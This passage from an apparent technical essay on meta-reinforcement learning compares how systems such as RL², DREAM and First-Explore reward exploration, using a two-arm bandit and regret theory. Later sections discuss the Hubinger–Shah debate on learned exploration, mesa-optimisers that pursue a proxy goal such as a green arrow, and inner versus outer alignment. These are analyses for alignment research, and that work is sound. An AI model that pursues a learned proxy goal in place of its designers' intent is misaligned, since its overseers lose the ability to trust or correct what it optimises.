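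A discount changes the answer without changing the tasks. If each pull counts for $g$ times as much as the one before, the later gains outweigh the loss when

$$g+g^2+\dots+g^{n-1}>\frac{4}{3}$$

With three pulls, the left side is 1.71 at a discount of 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.6, so an agent should explore at 0.9 but not at 0.6. At 0.6, exploring is worthwhile only with six or more pulls. Below a discount of 4/7 (about 0.57), it isn't worthwhile even in an endless trial.

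Jiang and colleagues used three attempts and a discount of 0.6 for LaMer, but this result does not carry over to their system, because its trials end at the first success. To apply their rule here, suppose A succeeds on half of all attempts, at random, and B always succeeds in 30 percent of tasks and never in the rest. If B succeeds, the trial ends, so the agent can't use what it learned. If B fails, the agent goes back to A, which it would have chosen anyway. So A is the best choice on every attempt, at any discount. Under this rule, information is useful only if a failure reveals something better to try next.

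MAGE rewards improvement, so without a discount only the last of its three episodes counts, and pulling B first wins by 0.65 to 0.5. But MAGE used a discount of 0.6. If the discount works as in LaMer, the three pulls have weights of 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, and pulling B first wins by only 0.51 to 0.50. The best policy still explores, but training could easily miss such a small advantage.

### When the first pull is free

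Now suppose that the first pull does not count, as in E-RL² with one exploration episode, but the agent still observes its payout. Pulling B first earns $0.65(n-1)$ over the scored pulls. If the agent pulls A first, it learns nothing and can't average 0.65 over the scored pulls. B is therefore the best first pull whenever at least one scored pull follows.

This remains true however low B's reward is in the bad tasks. If that reward were −100 instead of 0, pulling B first would earn 70.2 less on average than pulling A. Under trial return, pulling B first would then be worthwhile only in trials of at least 470 pulls. If the first pull's reward isn't counted, the agent should still pull B first, even in a trial of two pulls. That is the right choice if the first pull happens in a simulator, but not if it happens in a real setting such as a customer's kitchen.

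Even with the original payouts, making the first pull free is a poor training objective if the designer cares about total reward. In a trial of two pulls, the agent explores and earns 0.95 when it could have earned 1. Making two pulls free adds another problem, because the agent already knows the task after pulling B once. The second pull doesn't affect the score, so the objective doesn't determine which arm the agent picks, and picking the wrong one loses 0.5 of real reward.

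### Paying for information

DREAM's exploration policy earns reward for reducing uncertainty about the task. Before the first pull, the uncertainty is

$$-0.3\log_2 0.3-0.7\log_2 0.7\approx 0.88\text{ bits}$$

Pulling B removes all uncertainty about whether B gives a reward, and pulling A removes none. With an accurate decoder, the exploration policy receives 1.74 bits for pulling B when B gives a reward and 0.51 bits when it does not, for an expected 0.88 bits. If the agent can end its exploration episode without pulling an arm, B is worth pulling as long as DREAM's penalty per step is below 0.88 bits.

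The length of the trial doesn't appear in this reward, so it can matter only through the bottleneck, which determines what the task description contains. In the exact version of their objective, Liu and colleagues seek the description with the least information that still allows the best possible return in every task. That description always includes whether B pays, even if the agent has only one pull in which to use the fact. In the practical version, each bit carries a penalty of $\lambda$, so the fact is worth encoding only if its benefit, $0.15(n-1)$, exceeds $0.88\lambda$.

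A third arm shows why the bottleneck is needed. Suppose arm C gives a reward of 0.1 in half of all tasks and 0.2 in the other half, independently of B. Pulling C reveals one bit of information about the task, more than pulling B does, but C is never the best arm. An explorer rewarded for any information about the task would pull C first. DREAM's encoder would leave out C's reward, because knowing it does not increase return.

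### Adding up the rewards after training

First-Explore scores the exploration policy by the return of the exploitation episode that follows. That return averages 0.65 after a pull of B and 0.5 after a pull of A, so the exploration policy learns to pull B regardless of the trial's length.

The trial length $n$ matters when the designer chooses $k$, the number of exploration episodes. The return is $0.5n$ with $k=0$ and $0.3+0.65(n-1)$ with $k=1$. This is the same comparison as under trial return, so the designer chooses one exploration episode exactly when $n$ is at least 3. A second can't help, since nothing remains to be learned. First-Explore therefore achieves the highest trial return, although it trains neither its exploration policy nor its exploitation policy on that objective. It can do so here because a single pull reveals the whole task, so switching after a fixed number of episodes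 loses no reward.

Two details of *First-Explore, then Exploit* would need adjusting for this problem. Its exploitation policy always trains after at least one exploration episode, so the designer would also have to train it without any to make $k=0$ a fair option. The other detail is the starting value for record returns. Norman and Clune used 0, but then even an exploratory pull of A would count as informative, because the exploitation pull after it earns 0.5 and sets a record. With a starting value of 0.5, an exploratory pull would count only if the next exploitation pull earns 1.

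### Why an untrained agent learns to avoid B

All these results describe the best policy under each objective, which training may not find. At the start of training, an agent may choose its later pulls at random, whatever the first one revealed. Each later pull then earns 0.4 on average, halfway between 0.5 and 0.3. Pulling B first earns $0.3+0.4(n-1)$, and pulling A first earns $0.5+0.4(n-1)$. Pulling B first is therefore 0.2 worse at every $n$, even at $n=100$, where a competent agent would gain 14.65 by exploring. Training on trial return makes the first pull of B less likely, which is correct while the later pulls are random.

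Suppose instead that on each later pull the agent uses what its first pull taught it with probability $q$, and otherwise picks an arm at random. Each later pull now earns $0.15q$ more after B than after A. Exploring raises the trial return only if $0.15q(n-1)$ is greater than 0.2, or

$$q>\frac{4}{3(n-1)}$$

An agent with three pulls has to use its knowledge more than two thirds of the time. This threshold falls to about 15 percent with ten pulls and about 1.3 percent with 100. With two pulls, even using its knowledge every time is not enough.

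The table compares the training signals at the same level of skill.

| Score for the first pull | Advantage of B over A | Skill needed for B to come out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trial return | $0.15q(n-1)-0.2$ | $q$ above $4/(3(n-1))$ |
| Return after a free first pull | $0.15q(n-1)$ | Any $q$ above 0 |
| First-Explore's exploration score | $0.15q$ | Any $q$ above 0 |
| DREAM's information gain | 0.88 bits | None, but the decoder must be accurate |

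If the first pull's reward isn't counted, or in First-Explore, an agent with no skill has no reason to prefer or avoid B.

The formula gives only the direction of the next update for an agent with a given skill, so the low threshold for long trials doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep exploring. In Norman and Clune's bandit, most RL² agents stopped exploring even with 100 pulls. An agent that starts with $q$ near zero first learns to avoid B, which leaves it less practice at staying with B when B pays. B pays in only 30 percent of tasks, so an agent that starts with B half the time gets this practice in 15 percent of trials. If it starts with B once in 100 trials, the figure falls to 0.3 percent. Whether the agent keeps exploring depends on whether it learns to use the information from B before it stops trying B.

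### Cumulative and simple regret

Bandit theory makes a similar distinction between cumulative and simple regret. Cumulative regret, which Duan and colleagues' objective minimises, adds up the shortfall from the best arm on every pull. Simple regret counts only the shortfall of the arm the agent recommends at the end. An objective that counts only the reward from one final pull after exploration minimises simple regret.

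In the two-arm problem, the best arm pays 0.65 on average. An agent that always pulls A has a cumulative regret of $0.15n$, while one that pulls B first has a regret of 0.35 from that pull and none afterwards. If each agent then had to recommend an arm, the first would recommend A, with an average simple regret of 0.15, and the second would have a simple regret of zero.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the two measures with product testing. In a medical trial with severely ill patients, every wrong treatment does harm, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A company testing face creams before launch needs to worry only about the cream it eventually sells.

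Their main theorem shows that very low cumulative regret limits how good the final recommendation can be. It concerns arms that pay 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise 0. Suppose that a strategy guarantees, for every such bandit, an expected cumulative regret of at most some constant times $\varepsilon(n)$. Then for any three or more arms with different probabilities, none equal to 1, there is an order of the arms in which the expected simple regret is at least

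$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best arm, and $D$ is a constant that depends on the arms. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the higher this floor. (The order matters because a strategy that always recommends the first arm would sometimes be right by luck.)

The proof relies on the chance that the best arm pays nothing on its first few pulls. An agent with low cumulative regret soon stops pulling arms that look poor, so it may then abandon the best arm and never collect enough evidence to correct the mistake. Pulling the arms more evenly makes this mistake much rarer.

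The same effect appears when arm B is noisy. Suppose that in the good tasks B gives a reward of 1 on only 90 percent of pulls. If the first pull of B gives no reward, there is still a 4 percent chance that B is the better arm. Under trial return, pulling B again is worthwhile only if at least 32 pulls remain afterwards. An agent with another pull whose reward doesn't count should use it on B, which reduces its expected simple regret from 0.016 to 0.0016.

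The difference grows with the number of pulls. The best cumulative regret grows like the logarithm of $n$, and by the theorem, an agent that achieves it has simple regret that falls no faster than some power of $1/n$. If the agent instead pulls all arms equally often and recommends the one with the highest average reward, its simple regret falls exponentially. For three arms that pay with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, Bubeck and colleagues' upper bound on this simple regret is about 0.004 after 100 pulls of each arm and 0.00007 after 200. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes that the two measures call for different algorithms.

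An agent trained on trial return may still explore well, because low cumulative regret guarantees a fairly good recommendation. If the agent picks its recommendation uniformly at random from its $n$ past pulls, its expected simple regret is its cumulative regret divided by $n$. Bubeck and colleagues also stress that their lower bound describes very large $n$. In their simulations with 20 arms, a version of UCB1 gave better recommendations than equal exploration at moderate $n$, because it spent more of its pulls on the promising arms. Meta-RL trials are usually short. The theorem also assumes a guarantee for every possible bandit, while a meta-RL agent only has to do well on its own task distribution.

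Bubeck and colleagues turn a pure explorer into a strategy for minimizing cumulative regret. The strategy makes one exploratory pull and follows the resulting recommendation once, then makes another and follows the new recommendation twice, and so on. Of the first 100 pulls, 13 are exploratory. If the explorer's simple regret falls to zero, so does the strategy's average regret per pull. First-Explore also combines a separate explorer and exploiter to earn a high total reward, but it does all its exploring at the start.

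DREAM's information gain is closer to a third measure, the probability of identifying the best arm. That measure penalizes choosing a slightly worse arm as much as choosing a far worse one, whereas simple regret depends on how much worse the chosen arm is. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) reports that most pure-exploration research studies identification, and calls simple regret the field's least understood measure.

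### The objectives side by side

The table lists the main systems by what counts toward their training objective. "Policies" refers to separately trained behaviours, even if they share most of a network.

| System | Rewards scored | Policies | Training signal for exploration | What that signal ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-episode training | Current episode | One | Later reward in the same episode | Any benefit to later episodes |
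| RL² | All episodes, discounted by step | One | Reward to the end of the trial | Little, except rewards far in the future |
| LaMer | Attempts up to the first success, with later ones discounted | One | Success in this or a later attempt | Any use of information after a success |
| MAGE | Improvement between episodes, which without a discount adds up to the last episode's reward | One | Later improvement | Early reward, but only without a discount |
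| E-MAML | Episodes after the gradient update | One, updated within the trial | Return after the update | Early reward, except as data for the update |
| E-RL², and MR-Search with masking | Episodes after the free exploration phase | One | Return in the scored episodes | All reward and penalties in the free phase |
| DREAM | Episodes after exploration | Two | Information gained about the task description | Reward while exploring, and how much each encoded fact is worth |
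| First-Explore | The next exploitation episode in training, and the whole trial when choosing $k$ | Two | Return of the next exploitation episode | Its own reward, and any benefit to later exploration |

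## What counts as exploration, and relative to which objective

In the two-arm problem with three pulls, an agent that starts with arm B earns 0.2 less on the first pull than one that starts with the other arm, but 0.1 more over the whole trial. Starting with B gives up immediate reward for information, but it is also the action with the highest expected reward over the trial. Whether it counts as exploration therefore depends on whether exploration is defined relative to the reward from a single pull or from the whole trial.

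### Three meanings

Exploration can mean giving up reward in the current episode to learn something. It can also mean instrumental exploration, where the agent gathers information because this raises its training objective. Researchers also use the word for curiosity, where training rewards the agent for information itself, whether or not it is useful later.

Whether an agent sacrifices reward by exploring depends on what its reward is compared with. Hoppmann and Scholz describe a Bayes-optimal driver who brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, although this lengthens the first race. They note that such an agent typically earns less at first than one that already knows the track. But almost any agent new to the track would also earn less, even if it never tested the brakes. It is fairer to compare the driver's reward with the most that an agent with the same knowledge could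 earn in that episode.

Whether an action counts as exploration also depends on the span over which reward is summed. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic problem with two doors. Opening one door gives a reward of 10 for finding treasure, and opening the other gives −100 for finding a tiger. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1 and an unreliable hint. If earlier hints have made the agent 95 percent sure where the tiger is, opening the other door would earn 4.5 on average, so listening again lowers the reward for that step. It can still raise the return of the episode, because it makes the agent less likely to open the tiger's door. Similarly, the driver's brake test lowers the return of the first episode but raises the return of the trial.

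Some exploration involves no sacrifice at all, such as the first pull in a bandit whose arms all look equally good.

The table applies the three meanings to four systems. For DREAM and First-Explore, it describes the exploration policy.

| System | Sacrifice in the current episode | Instrumental to the training objective | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Only if later reward should make up for it | Yes, through reward later in the trial | No |
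| E-RL² | Possible, but the score ignores the loss | Yes, through the scored episodes | No |
| DREAM | Possible, but the score ignores the loss | Information is the objective | Yes, for information that the bottleneck keeps |
| First-Explore | Possible, but the score ignores the loss | Yes, through the next exploitation episode | No |

Wang and colleagues' eleventh arm shows how the first two meanings overlap in RL². Pulling that arm at the start of a trial lowers the reward for that pull but raises the trial return if the agent uses the result. The training algorithm makes this pull more likely for the same reason as any other action that leads to more reward.

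Exploration in E-RL² and First-Explore sacrifices real reward, but the training signal doesn't count that loss. Neither system is curious, since information is rewarded only if it improves a later return. DREAM rewards information directly, but its bottleneck drops facts that don't help the exploitation policy, such as the payout of arm C in the two-arm problem. DREAM's curiosity is therefore much closer to instrumental exploration than curiosity driven by a bonus for any new information.

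An agent can also gather information without exploring in any of these senses. For example, a greedy agent gathers information when low rewards from one arm lead it to switch to an untried one.

### Hubinger and Shah on learned exploration

AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated a related question online between 2019 and 2020. Hubinger had noticed a change in how reinforcement learning agents explore. Older algorithms follow a fixed rule, such as acting at random with a small probability. Many newer ones add a term to the objective, such as a bonus for varied behaviour, and let the policy learn how to explore.

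Hubinger argued that learned exploration makes safety harder to check. Adding random actions to a safe policy keeps it safe on average, provided that the environment is safe to act in at random. When exploration is learned, one policy both explores and exploits, so an engineer can't check the two separately.

Shah replied that Hubinger was mixing up two kinds of exploration. Across-episode exploration happens during training, when the algorithm collects varied runs to find out where the reward is. Within-episode exploration happens in a single run, when the policy tries to identify its environment and adapts to it. Shah's example of within-episode exploration was OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2, which trained on games with randomised settings and learned to check how much health a powerful monster had in the current game. Because a human-designed rule controls across-episode exploration,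 Shah thought the question of what a mesa-optimiser would explore for arises only within an episode.

In meta-RL, Shah's across-episode exploration corresponds to meta-exploration in the outer loop, and his within-episode exploration to what the agent does inside a trial.

Hubinger accepted the distinction. He argued that within-episode exploration arises naturally because it raises the episode's reward. Designers have to add an incentive for across-episode exploration, and that incentive can work against reward in the current episode. For example, an algorithm might crash a real car to get more data about crashes. Hubinger therefore proposed to define safe exploration as improving across-episode exploration. Shah had pointed out that machine learning researchers normally use the term for agents that avoid mistakes, even accidental ones.

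Hubinger and Shah also disagreed about whether across-episode exploration could arise without an added incentive. Hubinger thought it should, because an agent with a fixed goal benefits from getting better at pursuing it. Shah answered that deep reinforcement learning optimises within an episode, and that a planner working across episodes would be "quite a weird thing" to use. Hubinger later described the standard case much as Shah did, but kept an exception for an agent that is aware of its own training process.

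Alex Ray, who had worked on OpenAI's Safety Gym, questioned the distinction between the two kinds of exploration. Humans learn without episode boundaries, and Ray expected such boundaries to become obsolete for machines too, at which point the two kinds would merge. Shah replied that they can be distinguished without boundaries, by whether the outer optimiser incentivises the exploration. In every deep reinforcement learning algorithm he knew of, gradient descent incentivises some exploration and not the rest. Episode boundaries currently separate the two, but Shah expected the question of what the optimiser incentivises to remain relevant without them.

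### How a longer span moves the line

RL² shows that lengthening the span that training scores can change how Shah's test classifies an action. The maze agent could look into a side corridor for a shortcut to use in later episodes. If training scores each episode separately, nothing rewards looking, and the agent does it only because of the algorithm's randomness. If training scores the whole trial and enough episodes remain, gradient descent can reinforce looking. The maze and the information are the same in both cases.

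This is consistent with Shah's claim that deep reinforcement learning optimises within an episode, because the training algorithm in RL² treats the whole trial as one sequence, which makes the trial an episode in Shah's terms.

Optimizing reward over a longer span does not always make exploration worthwhile. In the two-arm problem, exploring doesn't increase expected return if the trial is very short or future rewards are heavily discounted. Whether exploration is worthwhile therefore also depends on how much reward the agent gives up to get information and how often it can use that information.

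"Incentivise" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the best policy under the objective or to the next training update. In Norman and Clune's bandit with a safe arm, the best policy explores, but early updates discourage exploration because the agent can't yet use what it finds. Shah's wording refers to gradient descent, so by his test, whether the same pull counts as exploration can change during training even if the objective doesn't.

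RL² partly achieves what Ray predicted. Within a trial, an episode boundary is little more than a flag in the network's input. But the agent's memory still resets between trials, when a new task begins, so training doesn't reward it for gathering information to use in the next trial. Even if a trial never ended, there would be a practical limit to how far ahead the agent learned to explore for if training discounted later rewards.

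Another participant in the debate suggested treating the whole series of episodes as one decision problem and minimising total regret. If a catastrophe would dominate that total, an algorithm with low regret has to be careful while still gathering information for later. Trial return also encourages this care, because a penalty in an exploratory episode counts as much as any other. Hubinger similarly argued that the other terms in the objective limit learned across-episode exploration. E-RL² and First-Explore remove that limit from their exploratory episodes, so penalties there do little to restrain the agent.

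### What the agent can find out and what stays fixed

Hubinger's main concern is that learned exploration helps a model pursue the goal it already has but does nothing to correct that goal. This concern applies wherever an episode ends. In his example, a model that should have learned to reach the end of a maze has instead learned to look for a green arrow. In a larger maze, exploration helps it search more effectively for the arrow, but doesn't lead it to try both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which is right. Hubinger called the first kind of search capability exploration and the second, which the model lacks, objective exploration.

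Meta-RL complicates this because the reward is often one of the unknowns in a trial. In Krazy World, for example, the agent has to find out which colour marks a goal. Hubinger's maze example assumes that the arrow and the end of the maze coincide throughout training. If some training mazes instead rewarded reaching the arrow and others rewarded reaching the end, and the agent could observe its rewards, it would learn to try both and stay with whichever gives reward. Hubinger said this behaviour would not appear.

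The agent learns the reward in its current task, but not whether the sum of that reward over the trial is the right objective. RL² scores every trial with the same formula, so learning about the formula can't change which action is best. That learning therefore has no value as information in Lidayan and colleagues' sense, and training doesn't reward the agent for questioning the formula. The same applies to whether the reward measures what the designer cares about. If a sensor registers a rinsed plate as clean in every training kitchen, the robot cook gains nothing by checking whether its owner agrees.

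This is an inference from the set-up, not an experimental result. It shows that training gives an agent no incentive to question the objective, but the agent might still do so as a by-product of something else it has learned.

Shah's reply to Hubinger also applies here. He said that an agent uncertain about its objective would explore that objective as it would anything else, according to the value of the information. He mentioned an assistant trained to work out through interaction what its partner wanted. He added that this requires a well-specified distribution over possible objectives.

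The two-arm problem shows how this could work. Suppose each trial has two pulls, and both count in half of the trials while only the second counts in the rest. If both count, the agent should start with A, which scores 1, compared with 0.95 for starting with B. If only the second counts, it should start with B, which scores 0.65, compared with 0.5 for starting with A. An agent that doesn't know which rule applies does best by always starting with B, which averages 0.80, while an agent that knows averages 0.825. Training would then reward the agent for checking which rule applies, as long as checking lowered its average score by less than 0.025.

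Uncertainty over objectives can therefore make exploring them worthwhile, as Shah argued. But in the example, the designer has to supply both rules, their probabilities and a reliable way to tell them apart. The agent learns to find out only what varies between training trials, so it learns to identify which of the two rules applies but has no reason to check whether a third would be better.

Hubinger agreed with the principle but thought the hard questions were still unanswered: what an agent with such uncertainty would look like, how to train or recognise one, and which distribution over objectives would be right. In meta-RL, the designer sets this distribution by choosing the training tasks, so it covers only the mistakes the designer thought to include.

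Outside that distribution, a well-trained agent may not act as if it lacks knowledge. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents treat uncertainty in new situations as if they knew the odds. The paper changes the meta-training procedure and reports that the resulting agents behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. Its experiments show that designers can train for this kind of caution in general decisions under risk and ambiguity, but they don't test whether an agent questions its own objective.

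### Return, a taste for information or habits

Shah's test concerns the base objective and doesn't settle what the trained agent pursues. Suppose a robot cook opens every cupboard when it enters a new kitchen. It might be planning for trial return and have worked out that looking will improve later dinners. It might have a mesa-objective that values information for its own sake. Or it might have no internal objective, only habits that worked well in training.

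Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to take the taste for information seriously, which is that training can save a model computation by giving it a goal that is easy to pursue and usually leads to a high score. In their comparison with human evolution, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, so it is much simpler for the child to dislike pain. The robot cook could similarly value information for its own sake, because wanting to look in unopened cupboards takes less computation than predicting future dinners. This shortcut works only if information reliably leads to reward in training. *First-Explore, then Exploit* similarly suggests that an agent trained on gradually harder tasks could develop "an analogue of curiosity".

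RL² also has memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to make an internal optimiser more likely, because a model with memory can store intermediate results and spend longer on a computation. Its hidden state carries over between episodes of a trial. In 2019 they described a network that keeps its state across episodes as an extreme case and "completely hypothetical", although RL², which they cite elsewhere in the same paper, already did this. They may have been counting a whole trial as one episode.

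Behaviour on the training tasks may not reveal whether an agent values information for its own sake or only as a means to higher return. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent that maximises button presses behaves just like one that maximises lamplight. Similarly, an agent that values information for its own sake behaves like one that pursues only return, as long as gathering the information increases return overall.

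Changing the task after training could separate the three explanations, because they predict different behaviour if the agent understands the change. For example, an agent might train on the two-arm problem with ten pulls, where starting with B is best. A researcher could then shorten the trial to two pulls, or keep ten and add arm C, whose payout of 0.1 or 0.2 is never worth knowing.

| What drives the agent | Two pulls | Ten pulls with arm C |
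|---|---|---|
| Trial return | Starts with A | Tries B, ignores C |
| A strong taste for information | Starts with B | Tries both B and C |
| A habit of trying B first | Starts with B | Tries B, ignores C |

The condition that the agent understands the changes is hard to meet in practice. A network trained only on ten-pull trials may choose B in a two-pull trial because it has never learned what a short trial means. Training it on short trials would rule out this explanation, but it would also teach the network to start with A in those trials, whatever drives its choices.

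### What behaviour and internal states show

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained recurrent networks with exact solutions. They trained the networks on ten prediction tasks, such as predicting the next coin toss in a series, and on four two-armed bandits, with 20 steps per trial. On the bandits, the training objective was discounted reward over the trial, as in RL².

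After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of Bayes-optimal agents. Separate training runs differed early on but ended in nearly the same behaviour. This supports the view that an agent trained on trial return explores just as much as trial return justifies, at least in tasks this simple.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the agents store. On a bandit whose arms either pay or don't, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only how often each arm has paid and how often it hasn't. The researchers trained a translator from the network's hidden states to the Bayes-optimal agent's states, and the translated states led to equivalent choices. Translation in the opposite direction was less accurate, probably because the network keeps distinctions that don't matter. For instance, a Bayes-optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads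 as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in two different ones.

The match between states is weak evidence on its own. On the bandits, translation into Bayes-optimal states often worked about as well for untrained networks as for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network keeps a trace of all its inputs, so a translator can recover the counts even if the network doesn't use them. Unlike the untrained networks, the trained network also makes choices that match those of the Bayes-optimal agent.

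The results show that the network keeps track of its evidence and acts on it as an agent maximising trial return would, but they don't settle what it pursues. It may represent return internally, or it may only have learned a very good set of habits. The Bayes-optimal agent in these bandits picks the arm with the higher Gittins index. Mikulik and colleagues computed those indices in advance, so an agent can follow them by looking up two numbers in a table and comparing them, without searching through plans. A network could therefore match the Bayes-optimal agent exactly and still hardly count as an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Mikulik and colleagues also caution that on harder tasks training may not reach the Bayes-optimal policy.

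Kuo and colleagues compared RL² with a version that also learns to predict its next observation and reward. On ordinary bandits, both came close to the best possible return, but the predictive version's internal states were much closer to Bayes-optimal beliefs. They then tested both on a bandit much like Wang and colleagues' game with the informative eleventh arm. The predictive version learned the best strategy, while RL² learned to pull the eleventh arm first but didn't consistently use the information from it.

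An agent that pays for information and then wastes it might seem to have a taste for information. Trial return can explain the behaviour too. In Wang and colleagues' version with five pulls, suppose the agent pulls the eleventh arm, uses the result with probability $u$ and otherwise searches the ten arms. It earns an average of

$$8.55+12u$$

When $u$ is above about 0.2, this is more than the 11 it would get from searching alone. Training on return can therefore teach an agent to give up reward for information that it uses in only a quarter of its trials. Kuo and colleagues attribute the waste to a poor internal representation of the task, which is consistent with this explanation.

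The closing remark in the E-MAML paper is hard to interpret. Stadie and colleagues hope for agents that "truly *want* to explore rather than being forced to explore by mathematical trickery", and suggest learning a curiosity signal or intrinsic rewards that convey long-term goals. But those would also be part of an objective, and exploration learned from them would result from training just as much as an E-MAML agent's does.

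The contrast makes more sense as one between mesa-objectives. An agent that wants to explore would value information in itself, while the other kind would explore only as a means to something else. On that reading, it isn't clear that a designer should prefer the first agent, since it would also pull arm C.

### Whether DREAM's explorer is trained on task reward

The base objective is clearly trial return for RL², but it is harder to identify for DREAM's exploration policy. Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective as whatever criterion the base optimiser uses to choose between possible systems. DREAM rewards the exploration policy for information about the task description, so task reward is not the policy's base objective under this definition. The policy receives the task's own rewards only as observations. Those rewards influence its training indirectly, by shaping the encoder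 that produces the description.

Suppose that, after training in the 3D room, the designer freezes the encoder and decoder and changes the rewards so that an object of any colour earns +1. If the explorer's observations stay the same, it still earns its full reward for reading the sign. First-Explore's exploration policy, however, is scored by the return of the next exploitation episode, so it would lose its incentive to read the sign once the exploitation policy had learned that any colour earns +1.

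One could instead treat all of DREAM's networks as a single system. Liu and colleagues give its overall goal as return in the exploitation episodes, and their consistency result shows that optimising the separate objectives achieves this goal under certain conditions. But two objectives can have the same best solution and still rank other solutions differently. If the exploration episode is too short to learn everything, information gain can favour finding the shelf that holds a spice over finding the cupboard that holds the only pot, even though the pot matters more for return.

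The explorer's objective also changes during training, because the encoder learns at the same time. At first, the explorer earns reward for information about a description that has little to do with what the task requires. Its objective comes to reflect task reward only as the exploitation policy and encoder improve.

Where a designer should look for a fault depends on which objectives differ. Hubinger and colleagues call a mismatch between the designer's intention and the base objective an outer alignment problem, and a mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective an inner alignment problem. An RL² agent that had learned to value information for its own sake would have an inner alignment problem, which the designer could not find by reading its reward formula. A DREAM explorer that studies the spice shelf but fails to find the pot has an outer alignment problem, because its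 reward formula favours that behaviour.
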